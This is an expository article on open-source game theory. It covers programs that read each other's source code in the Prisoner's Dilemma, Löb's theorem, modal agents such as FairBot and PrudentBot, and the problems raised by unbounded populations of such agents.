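# Reasoning about unbounded populations of agents that inspect one another's source code

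## Programs that read each other, and three kinds of unbounded population

A program game is a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the others as input and outputs an action for its owner. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, named the subject, which lies between game theory, computer science and mathematical logic, open-source game theory. They had in mind both software agents and human institutions, such as companies that can read one another's bylaws. Most of the theory deals with two programs. When there is no upper limit on the number of programs, it is harder to work out what they do, and in some cases it is unclear whether the question has an answer.

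### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row gets one unit more by defecting, whatever Column does, and the same holds for Column. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. The game is "one-shot", so neither player can punish a defection in a later round.

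Anatol Rapoport argued in 1966 that the players should cooperate anyway, because two fully rational players in the same position will reason alike and so choose alike, which leaves them a choice between 2 each and 1 each. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the players with programs to avoid the questions about free will and backwards causation that this argument raises. Each program gets the text of its opponent, an idea Howard credited to the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their code numbers written on their foreheads. Howard's program MIRROR, now usually called CliqueBot, cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

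If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the deviator gets at most 1. So neither player gains by deviating. The payoffs are the same as before, but changing one's program now also changes the opponent's action, because the opponent's program reads the change. Howard also imagined a tournament of five CliqueBots and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays every other program once. Each defector scores 9 and each CliqueBot scores 13.

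R. P. McAfee had reached the same result independently in an unpublished 1984 article, which came to light as Howard's paper went to press. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) introduced the general concept. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program, and no player can gain by being the only one to submit a different program. Letting programs read each other's code adds the cooperative equilibrium, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, because two programs that always defect (DefectBots) are best replies to each other.

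CliqueBot is weak because it compares programs' texts and ignores their behaviour. Howard pointed out that adding a few spaces to one line produces a program that works identically but is no longer recognised by the original. According to Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, programmers in two communities would probably each write their own version of CliqueBot, and the two versions would defect against each other. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the game. Another repair is to give the program a list of acceptable texts, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that such a list is still brittle and leaves all the reasoning about whom to trust to someone outside the program.

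Checking what the other program does would be better, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, and two programs that each run the other to find out will never finish. Barasz and colleagues instead develop agents that look for a proof. Their agent FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

### Self-reference, arithmetic and proof search

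CliqueBot has to compare its opponent with itself, but a program cannot simply contain a full copy of its own text, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Quining avoids this regress. Howard's BASIC program consists of eighteen lines of instructions, the same eighteen lines stored as data, and an end marker. To check an opponent, it reads its data twice, comparing it first with the opponent's instructions and then with the opponent's data. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that programs in general can refer to their own text. The diagonal lemma gives a similar result for formulas. For any property ψ that a formula's code number might have, there is a sentence φ that is provably equivalent to "ψ holds of the code number of φ". Krakovna and Kramár (2015), in *Fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case*, use a version with a parameter, in which one formula φ(n)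 refers to itself and also to a number n. A single formula can then describe agents 0, 1, 2 and so on, each with its own references to the others.

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. PA can also describe programs, because every text and every finished run of a program can be coded as a number. "Program A, on reading program B, outputs C" becomes a claim that a number with certain arithmetical properties exists. This works for programs in any language, so an agent written in one language can reason about an opponent written in another. Proofs are also finite texts, so PA can express "PA proves p", which logicians write □p. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but unless PA is inconsistent, it cannot prove that there is no PA proof of DefectBot cooperating.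 An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof that PA does not prove some statement would also show that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is in fact inconsistent. Barasz and colleagues therefore also use a sequence of stronger theories. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the consistency of PA+1, and so on.

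Proof search can be very crude. Critch and colleagues write out a procedure that goes through all strings up to some length k in alphabetical order, runs a proof checker on each, and reports success if one is a valid proof of the hypothesis. If the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, a success is conclusive, but a failure may only mean that k was too small. One of their agents cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. With k = 10 it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof fits into ten characters, but with k = 1,000,000,000 it finds the proof and defects. Barasz and colleagues mostly drop the limit and let the action depend on whether any proof exists. Nobody can run such an agent directly, since an unsuccessful search would never end, so they define it as a formula of PA with a blank for the opponent's code number. The agent counts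 as cooperating when the completed formula is true of the natural numbers.

### Three senses of "unbounded"

A claim about "arbitrarily many" programs can mean three different things.

An unbounded population can mean that a theorem holds for every finite number n of players. Tennenholtz's main result is of this kind. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold that player, using possibly random strategies, when the player makes the best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above it is 1. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs attainable in program equilibrium are exactly those that some combination of independently chosen strategies produces and that give every player at least their threat point. In the proof, all n players submit the same program, which contains the action each player should take and, for each possible deviator, the strategy every other player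 should use to punish them. Each copy compares the other players' texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its part; if player i's text differs, it plays its share of the punishment for i. This works for any finite n, but the program contains n(n−1) punishment strategies and makes a comparison for each other player, so its text grows with n and would be infinitely long for an infinite group.

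A second meaning of "unbounded" is that infinitely many agents, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, all act at once. No agent can read a list of all the other texts, but it can use a finite recipe that produces the text of agent n for any n. Quining with a parameter supplies this recipe. Unlike a finite line of agents, this population has no last agent, so arguments that work backwards from the end of the line don't apply.

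Finally, a game between only two programs can involve infinitely many others that their code mentions. Howard had already noticed a small version of this, in which programs P and Q each recognise the other but neither recognises itself. The agents of Barasz and colleagues can also base their actions on how an opponent would treat a third program, but only a simpler one, so the references eventually end. Krakovna and Kramár dropped that restriction. Their ProcrastinationBot number N cooperates with an opponent if it can prove, in PA+N, that the opponent would cooperate with ProcrastinationBot number N+1. When number 0 plays a copy of itself, its action depends on how number 0 treats number 1, which depends on how number 1 treats its own copy, which depends on how number 1 treats number 2, and so on without end. Kramár (2015), in *Infinite modal combat: some observations*, considers a wider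 class, in which all members of an infinite family share one formula and differ only in which other members they refer to.

A match between two ProcrastinationBots thus raises much the same problem as an infinite row of agents who all act at once. In both cases an action depends on an endless series of further actions, and the same notation can describe both.

### Populations as systems of equations

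Let pₙ stand for "agent n cooperates". Each agent's rule then becomes an equation

pₙ ↔ φₙ,

where ↔ means "if and only if" and φₙ is a condition on the actions of other agents, possibly including agent n itself. The dependency graph of the population has one point for each agent and an arrow from each agent to every agent whose action appears in its condition. For two ProcrastinationBots the variables stand for matches between members of the family, but the form is the same.

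A stable outcome is an assignment of actions to all agents that makes every equation true at once. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, introduced the idea for program games under the name "coherent outcome". They found that two agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can have any number of stable outcomes from none to four:

| Agent 1 cooperates iff | Agent 2 cooperates iff | Stable outcomes (agent 1, agent 2) |
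|---|---|---|
| agent 1 defects | any condition | none |
| always | never | (C, D) |
| agent 2 cooperates | agent 1 cooperates | (C, C), (D, D) |
| both cooperate | at least one cooperates | (C, C), (D, C), (D, D) |
| agent 1 cooperates | agent 2 cooperates | all four |

Larger groups can have less obvious outcomes. In a group of five voters, for example, three might vote yes if and only if a majority does, and the other two if and only if everybody does. Unanimous yes and unanimous no are both stable, but so is the split in which only the three majority-followers vote yes. Checking whether a proposed outcome is stable is quick even in a large group, but deciding whether any stable outcome exists is much harder. Van der Hoek and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving NP-complete problems.

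Whether an outcome is stable depends only on the programs the players have already chosen, whereas a program equilibrium also requires that no player could gain by choosing a different program. If two programs always cooperate, mutual cooperation is their only stable outcome, but the pair is not a program equilibrium, because either player could submit DefectBot and get 3 instead of 2. The definition of equilibrium also assumes that every combination of programs leads to definite payoffs. Tennenholtz ensured this by using a language of loop-free programs that compare texts, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) does so by admitting only programs that halt against one another. Once a program's rule refers to the behaviour of others, the resulting system of equations may have no solution or several, and then nobody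 can compute a payoff until something determines what happens. Critch and colleagues similarly criticise the practice of going straight to equilibria, because it makes little sense to model designers as being in equilibrium if they cannot foresee the outcome of a single game.

If the dependency graph is finite and has no cycles, however, there is exactly one stable outcome. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove this by starting with the agents that consult nobody. A finite graph without cycles always has at least one such agent, and the actions of these agents follow from their own rules. The actions of agents that consult only this first group can be determined next, and so on until every agent has an action.

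### The endless line

Now let agent n consult agent n+1, for every n. The graph is a single line of arrows

0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → …

with no cycles anywhere. But every agent consults somebody, so the proof just described has no place to begin. This is more than a gap in the proof. Let each agent cooperate exactly when the next one does:

pₙ ↔ pₙ₊₁ for every n.

Agent 1 must act as agent 0 does, agent 2 as agent 1 does, and so on along the line. Exactly two outcomes therefore satisfy every equation, one in which all the agents cooperate and one in which they all defect. An infinite acyclic graph, unlike a finite one, does not guarantee a single outcome.

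A finite line ends at an agent N that consults nobody. If agent N always cooperates, then agent N−1 cooperates, then agent N−2, and so on back to agent 0. If agent N always defects, everyone defects. The last agent determines what all the others do, however long the line is and even when agent 0 never examines it directly. Studying longer and longer finite lines therefore cannot show what the endless line does, because their behavior always depends on a last agent, which the endless line lacks.

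The example raises three questions about any unbounded population. The first is whether a stable outcome exists. The endless line has two, but three agents in a ring, each doing the opposite of the next, have none, because following the rule once round the ring would require agent 1 to do the opposite of what it does. The second is which outcome occurs if there are several. The equations of the endless line favour neither universal cooperation nor universal defection, so anything that favours one must come from elsewhere, such as how the agents find out about each other.

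The remaining question is whether a proved outcome must happen. Suppose each agent on the endless line tries to follow its rule by running the next agent's program and copying the result. Agent 0 runs agent 1, which runs agent 2, and so on, so no program ever returns an action, even though the equations have two solutions. Agents that rely on proofs need not get stuck like this, because a finite proof can cover infinitely many agents. But if each agent's confidence that a task will get done rests on a proof about the next agent, it is not obvious that any of them will ever do it.

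## Reasoning by proof: how a finite group comes to cooperate

FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, defects against DefectBot, since no such proof exists if PA proves only true statements. It cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, because a short proof exists. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. One might expect them to defect, because each needs a proof about the other before it cooperates and neither has an instruction to go first, so both searches would seem to fail. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) lays out this reasoning and refutes it. Barasz and colleagues built a general theory on Slepnev's argument, which depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

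### Löb's theorem

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes □φ, which PA can use inside its own proofs, from "PA ⊢ φ", a remark from outside PA that a proof of φ exists. Löb's theorem connects the two:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □φ → φ, meaning that if PA proves φ then φ is true, only for sentences φ that it can prove anyway. This is so even though anyone who trusts PA believes the implication for every φ. If φ is a contradiction, written ⊥, then □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥. Levine points out that this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

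The theorem is just as odd when one uses it to prove something. To prove φ, it is enough to show that φ would follow if a proof of φ existed. That resembles assuming the conclusion, but the assumption is only that φ is provable, and the proof of the theorem shows why this is legitimate. It needs three facts about provability, which Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, label D1 to D3:

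- D1: if PA proves σ, then PA proves □σ.
- D2: PA proves □(σ → π) → (□σ → □π).
- D3: PA proves □σ → □□σ.

Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ ("if ψ is provable, then φ").

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | ψ implies □ψ → φ; D1 and D2 |
| 2 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | line 1 and D2 |
| 3 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
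| 4 | □ψ → □φ | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → φ | line 4 and the supposition □φ → φ |
| 6 | ψ | line 5 is equivalent to ψ |
| 7 | □ψ | line 6 and D1 |
| 8 | φ | lines 5 and 7 |

### From two FairBots to n

Take two FairBots written by different people, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Barasz and colleagues call the following argument a Löbian circle.

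| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B and □B → A | each FairBot cooperates if it finds its proof |
| 2 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | line 1 |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem |

PA therefore proves that both agents cooperate, so both searches succeed and the agents do cooperate. The argument doesn't require them to have the same source code. They can also use different formal systems, as long as both systems prove everything that some common system proves, and Löb's theorem and the reasoning above work in the common one. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot searches for proofs in PA+1 and another searches in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The agents cooperate even though their systems contradict each other.

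*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives that the pair is also a program equilibrium. If one player replaces FairBot with another program, the other player's FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the new program cooperates. With the payoffs used earlier, the new program gets 2 if both cooperate and at most 1 otherwise.

The argument extends to any finite number of agents. Suppose each of n agents cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that all the others cooperate. Write pᵢ for "agent i cooperates", and let A now be the sentence p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ.

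1. A proof of A yields, for each agent i, a proof that all the agents other than i cooperate.
2. Agent i cooperates if it finds such a proof, so PA proves □A → pᵢ for each i.
3. Combining these n implications, PA proves □A → A.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A, so everyone cooperates.

The agents can cooperate while checking much less. If they stand in a ring and each looks only for a proof that the next one cooperates, a proof of A still gives every agent the proof it needs. Step 3 depends on n being finite, because an infinite conjunction is not a sentence of PA. For an infinite population, A must be stated in a different way.

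If one member of the group defects, the others search for a proof of a false statement, find none, and defect too. If every player prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, no one gains by switching to defection, so the group is in program equilibrium. However, a single faulty member can end cooperation for everyone in the same way. Group size also affects proof length, which matters when the agents have limited time to search.

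### Modal agents and rank

The derivations above used only a few properties of □, and Gödel-Löb logic, or GL, collects them. GL has the usual rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if", plus D2, Löb's theorem in the form □(□p → p) → □p, and a rule that allows a box in front of anything already proved. Robert Solovay proved that the theorems of GL are exactly the formulas that PA proves no matter which arithmetical sentences replace the letters. Saitou and Noguchi checked his proof in the proof assistant Lean. GL is also decidable, so an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. But GL has no quantifiers, as the introductory page *modal combat* notes, so no GL formula can express "for every agent".

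Barasz and colleagues define a modal agent as one whose action is fixed by a GL formula about its opponent's behaviour. Write X(Z) for "X cooperates with Z". Agent X is modal if there are a formula φ and a finite list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₘ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₘ)).

The formula φ must be guarded, meaning that every mention of an action is inside a box. FairBot's formula is □Z(X). An agent that copied its opponent's action directly, with the formula Z(X), would not be modal.

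"Simpler" means "of lower rank". An agent of rank 0 considers only how its opponent treats the agent itself. An agent of rank 1 can also consider how its opponent treats agents of rank 0, and in general an agent can consider only third parties of lower rank than its own. Without this restriction, X might consider how Z treats Y₁, whose behavior depends on how its opponent treats Y₂, and so on forever. Barasz and colleagues introduced rank to prevent this regress, and compare it to Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which avoids paradoxes by sorting mathematical objects into levels. Since ranks are natural numbers and fall with each reference, every series of references ends. The restriction excludes the ProcrastinationBots described earlier, each of which refers to the next.

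### One solution for every finite guarded system

A match between modal agents gives a system of equations like those in the previous section, except that every action on the right-hand side stands inside a box. This changes which systems have solutions. According to the modal fixed point theorem, if p occurs in φ(p) only inside boxes, then there is a formula ψ without p such that GL proves

ψ ↔ φ(ψ).

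φ may also contain other letters, which can then appear in ψ. This result is the de Jongh-Sambin theorem. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) traces its later proofs and extensions, including a 2009 proof by Luca Alberucci and Alessandro Facchini that uses the modal μ-calculus, a logic designed for fixed points.

| Equation | Solutions |
|---|---|
| p ↔ p | every sentence |
| p ↔ □p | any provable sentence |
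| p ↔ ¬p | none |
| p ↔ ¬□p | "PA is consistent", ¬□⊥ |

Adding a box gives exactly one solution to the equation in the first row, which had more than one, and to the equation in the third, which had none. The last equation describes an agent that cooperates if and only if there is no proof that it does. This agent cooperates because PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove that it cooperates.

A second theorem gives uniqueness. If PA proves that two sentences p and p′ both solve the same guarded equation, then PA proves p ↔ p′. The proof again uses Löb's theorem. Suppose that PA proves p ↔ p′. Then any boxed statement about p is equivalent to the same statement about p′, and since p and p′ appear in φ only inside boxes, φ(p) ↔ φ(p′). Because p and p′ solve the equation, φ(p) is equivalent to p and φ(p′) to p′, so p ↔ p′. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □(p ↔ p′) → (p ↔ p′), and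 by Löb's theorem it proves p ↔ p′.

Both theorems extend to any finite number of agents. One solves the first equation for p₁ in terms of the other letters, substitutes the result into the remaining equations, and repeats. The version that Barasz and colleagues use guarantees that letters guarded at the start stay guarded after each substitution, so the process can continue. Every finite guarded system therefore has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence.

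For finite guarded groups, this settles two of the questions raised by the endless line, because a solution always exists and is unique. If two agents simply copy each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, but two FairBots can only cooperate. Barasz and colleagues trace the asymmetry to FairBot's rule, which has each agent cooperate when it finds a proof that the other cooperates. If each agent instead defects if and only if it finds a proof that the other defects, the same argument makes both defect, so the theorems guarantee a single outcome but not necessarily a good one.

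### Calculating the outcome

Nobody has to search through proofs to find the solution. One can evaluate the agents' formulas in a series of imagined worlds W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, using one rule for boxes:

□φ is true in Wₙ if and only if φ is true in all of W₀, …, Wₙ₋₁.

No world comes before W₀, so every boxed formula is true there. In a guarded system, the actions in Wₙ depend only on earlier worlds, so we can fill in a table from left to right.

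Each world corresponds to a different assumption about PA. In W₀, PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. In W₁, PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, and each further world rules out one more level of inconsistency. In reality, PA, PA+1 and all later theories in the sequence are consistent, and Barasz and colleagues determine an agent's action under these assumptions. The agent's true action is therefore the one its row of the table settles on.

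Every row settles. As n grows, the statement inside a box has to be true in more worlds, so the box can change from true to false but never back. A finite system has only finitely many boxes, so these changes must end. Once no box, including those nested inside others, changes from one world to the next, none will change again.

Take a group of three in which agents 1 and 2 are FairBots that each require a proof that both other members cooperate, and agent 3 is DefectBot.

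| Agent's rule | W₀ | W₁ | W₂ | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ ↔ □(p₂ ∧ p₃) | C | D | D | D |
| p₂ ↔ □(p₁ ∧ p₃) | C | D | D | D |
| p₃ ↔ ⊥ | D | D | D | D |

In W₀ both boxes are true, so both FairBots cooperate, while DefectBot defects as always. Agent 1 cooperates in W₁ only if agents 2 and 3 both cooperated in W₀. Agent 3 did not, so the box is false and agent 1 defects. Agent 2 defects for the same reason. Nothing changes in W₂, so all three defect.

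Replacing DefectBot with a third FairBot makes every entry in the table a C. If DefectBot stays, the two FairBots' rows also become all C under a milder rule, where each FairBot needs a proof only that at least one other member cooperates. Their formulas become □(p₂ ∨ p₃) and □(p₁ ∨ p₃). Both agents cooperate in W₀, which makes both boxes true in W₁, and so on. DefectBot benefits from their cooperation if the game gives everyone a share.

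The method also handles the ring of three agents that each do the opposite of the next, which had no stable outcome. If each agent instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that the next one cooperates, then p₁ ↔ ¬□p₂, p₂ ↔ ¬□p₃ and p₃ ↔ ¬□p₁. In W₀ all the boxes are true and everyone defects. In W₁ and every later world the boxes are false and everyone cooperates. All three can cooperate because each now responds to what PA can prove about the next agent rather than to what that agent does, and PA does not prove that any of them cooperates.

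The position of the last change shows how strong a theory must be to prove the outcome. PA proves what holds in every world. PA+1 adds the assumption that PA is consistent, which excludes W₀, and PA+2 also excludes W₁. In the table above, PA+1 therefore proves that the two FairBots defect, but PA does not.

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that does this kind of calculation, and Critch and colleagues describe it as efficient enough for tournaments between dozens of modal agents. Duclaux and colleagues report that A. M. Berns formalized the theory of modal agents in Lean in 2026.

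### PrudentBot and failed searches

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could safely defect and get 3. Some readers may find this a decent way to treat a trusting opponent. Barasz and colleagues consider it a flaw and attribute the opposite intuition to a habit of picturing programs as people. In their deliberately silly counterexample, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus has in a sense "cooperated" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would feel obliged to spread it in return.

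Their improved agent, PrudentBot, cooperates with X if and only if two searches succeed:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The second search tests whether the opponent's cooperation depends on how others behave. CooperateBot fails the test, because it cooperates even with DefectBot. As a modal formula, PrudentBot's rule is

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)),

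where PB and DB stand for PrudentBot and DefectBot, and the condition ¬□⊥ adds the assumption that PA is consistent. The table gives PrudentBot's actions.

| Opponent | W₀ | W₁ | W₂ | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |

PrudentBot's second search needs PA+1 because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects only because its search for a proof fails, and PA cannot prove that such a search fails. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot in W₀, where everything is provable, and defects from W₁ onwards. It would therefore fail a test in PA, which has to hold in W₀ too, but it passes one in PA+1, which only has to hold from W₁ onwards. A PrudentBot that used PA for both searches would not even cooperate with its own copy. Barasz and colleagues add that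 a still stronger theory for the second search would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without becoming exploitable, meaning that it would still never cooperate with an opponent that defects against it.

PrudentBot has rank 1 because it checks how its opponent treats DefectBot. No agent of rank 0 can provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. Suppose X has rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates with X. X's formula depends only on how its opponent treats X, and both FairBot and CooperateBot provably cooperate with X, so X cooperates with CooperateBot too. An agent therefore has to check how its opponent treats a third agent to tell a conditional cooperator from an unconditional one.

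### Behaviour instead of text

Barasz and colleagues call two agents behaviourally equivalent if PA proves that they take the same action against every opponent. They prove in Theorem 4.8 that a modal agent treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike. The agent's formula refers only to the opponent's actions, and replacing a statement about one of these actions with a provably equivalent statement does not change the result. Differences in spacing, programming language or even the entire algorithm do not matter as long as PA can prove that the opponents behave the same.

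This removes the weakness of CliqueBot, which defects against a reformatted copy of itself. It also proves that CliqueBot is not a modal agent. Letting an agent reason about its own actions, or about those of the simpler agents it consults, does not produce a new kind of agent. Barasz and colleagues show that the fixed point theorem can eliminate such references, leaving an ordinary modal agent of the same rank.

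Some sensible rules fall outside the class because it has no quantifiers. One example, which Barasz and colleagues leave as an open problem, is an agent that cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that *no* program can exploit that opponent.

### Why there is no best agent

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against the familiar opponents, but no program does best against every opponent, because for any program X someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues found several reasons why considering only modal agents does not solve this problem.

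Opponents can still reward or punish arbitrary behaviour. If two modal agents X and Y act differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with X and defects against Y. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which sensibly defects against DefectBot.

Another difficulty is that whether an agent can be exploited may depend on which opponents are allowed. JustBot cooperates with X if and only if it finds a proof that X cooperates with FairBot, whatever X does to JustBot. A program that recognises FairBot's exact text, cooperates with it and defects against everything else will therefore exploit JustBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because JustBot and FairBot are behaviourally equivalent and, by Theorem 4.8, every modal agent treats them alike.

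Finally, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot misses the chance to cooperate with some opponents that start cooperating late. One such opponent, WaitFairBot, has a number K and defects in all the worlds from W₀ to W_K. After that, it cooperates only if its opponent cooperated in W_K and has kept doing so. The modal agent defects against DefectBot from some world onwards. If K is large enough, W_K comes after that point, and WaitFairBot has so far behaved exactly like DefectBot, so the agent defects in W_K. WaitFairBot then defects in every later world.

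Barasz and colleagues still think PrudentBot is good enough for the opponents it is likely to meet, since nobody has much reason to build a TrollBot. They did not find a way to make that judgement precise.

### More players and other games

Barasz and colleagues left open the problem of games with more than two players. The derivation for n FairBots does not solve it, because it assumes that every agent is looking for a proof of the same outcome. In Barasz and colleagues' example, three agents must divide a fixed prize, which they lose unless a majority accepts some division. Proof search can confirm that the others will accept a given split, but it does not determine which split the agents should look for. Two-player games with several good outcomes have this problem too.

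Mennen's *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definitions to any finite number of players and actions, but some of the resulting games have no equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they differ. Nash's theorem gives the ordinary game an equilibrium in which both choose at random. If the players instead choose modal agents, there is no equilibrium, even when they choose at random. Every modal agent's action settles after finitely many worlds, so for any finite set of modal agents there is another that waits until they have all settled and then beats each of them. A random choice among infinitely many agents still puts almost all its probability on finitely many, so each player always has a reply that wins almost every time.

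Mennen fixes this by letting the agents randomise, with rules that depend on what they can prove about the others' probabilities. Every finite game then has an equilibrium, provided its payoffs are algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with integer coefficients). Mennen also proves a stronger result that generalises the Löbian circle. It starts from an equilibrium of the game and an outcome that is better for at least one player and worse for none. Each agent plays its part in the better outcome if it can prove that all the others play theirs, and otherwise plays its part in the original equilibrium. By Löb's theorem all the proofs exist, so the better outcome occurs. If a player deviates, the others play the original equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating. The construction works for any finite number of players, but the same target outcome must be written into all the agents.

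It also does not prevent coalitions from forming. Mennen considers three pirates who each propose a division of ten gold coins and lose everything unless two proposals match. Whatever the three do, some pair would do better by agreeing on a division that takes the third pirate's share. No choice of modal agents is stable against such pairs, even if the agents can randomise.

In another example, Mennen raises the payoff for defecting against a cooperator to 10 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 2, but they would average 5 each if they could take turns exploiting each other. Modal agents can coordinate who exploits whom in a single game without a shared coin toss, because their actions in the early worlds don't count towards the outcome and can carry messages. One player picks an agent at random, and the other player's agent identifies it from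 its actions in those worlds. Mennen constructs an equilibrium with an average payoff of 5 each, in which the players choose at random from infinitely many agents of ever higher rank. If ranks have an upper limit and the agents do not randomise, no equilibrium gives either player more than 2. The limit on rank ensures that each agent has a definite meaning, but the players here need ranks without an upper limit to reach the best outcome.

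## What happens to cost and reliability as a finite group grows

Modal agents can search through infinitely many proofs, but real programs have to stop at some limit. As a group grows, the proof it needs may exceed that limit, because a statement about all the members is longer and may take longer to prove. Programs that run one another's code instead of searching for proofs have a different problem, since each run may start several more.

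### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Let □ₖp mean that p has a proof of at most k characters. FairBotₖ is FairBot with its search limited to proofs of that length. Critch and colleagues later renamed it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two copies of this program cooperate once k is large enough. The proof uses a bounded version of Löb's theorem, for a statement p(k) with a parameter k and a computable limit f(k) on proof length:

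Suppose PA proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then there is a threshold K such that PA proves p(k) for every k > K.

The limit must grow fast enough to satisfy

f(k) ≻ e(O(log k)).

Here O(log k) means a quantity that grows no faster than a multiple of log k, and ≻ means "eventually exceeds every multiple of". If a proof has m characters, the system can prove in e(m) characters that such a proof exists. Critch expects e(m) to be roughly proportional to m in practical systems, in which case f(k) only has to outgrow log k.

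The logarithm appears because the number k has about log k binary digits. As in the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem, one constructs a self-referential sentence, but this one has a parameter k. The sentence ψ(k) is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g(k) grows faster than log k but slowly enough to leave room within f(k). A single proof of fixed length establishes ψ(k) for all large k. Getting a proof for one particular k takes a few more lines containing that number, which adds about log k characters. For large k, the resulting proof of ψ(k) fits within g(k) characters, so p(k) follows.

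When two copies of FairBotₖ play each other, p(k) is the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ" and f(k) is k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, each copy finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. By the theorem, both copies cooperate for every k above the threshold. If k is too small for any proof to fit, both defect.

A second theorem covers agents with different source code. Since longer programs take longer to reason about, each agent gets an extra allowance G(ℓ) that depends on the length ℓ of its opponent's source code. Any two agents that cooperate when they find a proof within this extended limit will cooperate with each other if both have large enough parameters and G grows fast enough. If e(m) is proportional to m, an allowance of 7ℓ² is enough.

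The same method works for any fixed number n of agents if p(k) is "all n agents cooperate", so there is a threshold for each n. But Critch's proof deals with two agents and shows only that a threshold exists. Duclaux and colleagues studied bounded agents in more detail, but they also considered only two-player games and did not calculate thresholds. Neither work bounds k as a function of n.

Duclaux and colleagues measure proofs in characters and count a proof as at least as long as the statement it proves. If that statement lists all n agents separately, k must grow at least in proportion to n. If the agents follow a common pattern, the list can be replaced by "every agent numbered below n cooperates", which takes only about log n characters. This removes one reason for k to grow quickly, but it does not show how long the proof must be.

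### A machine-checked version and the cost of failed searches

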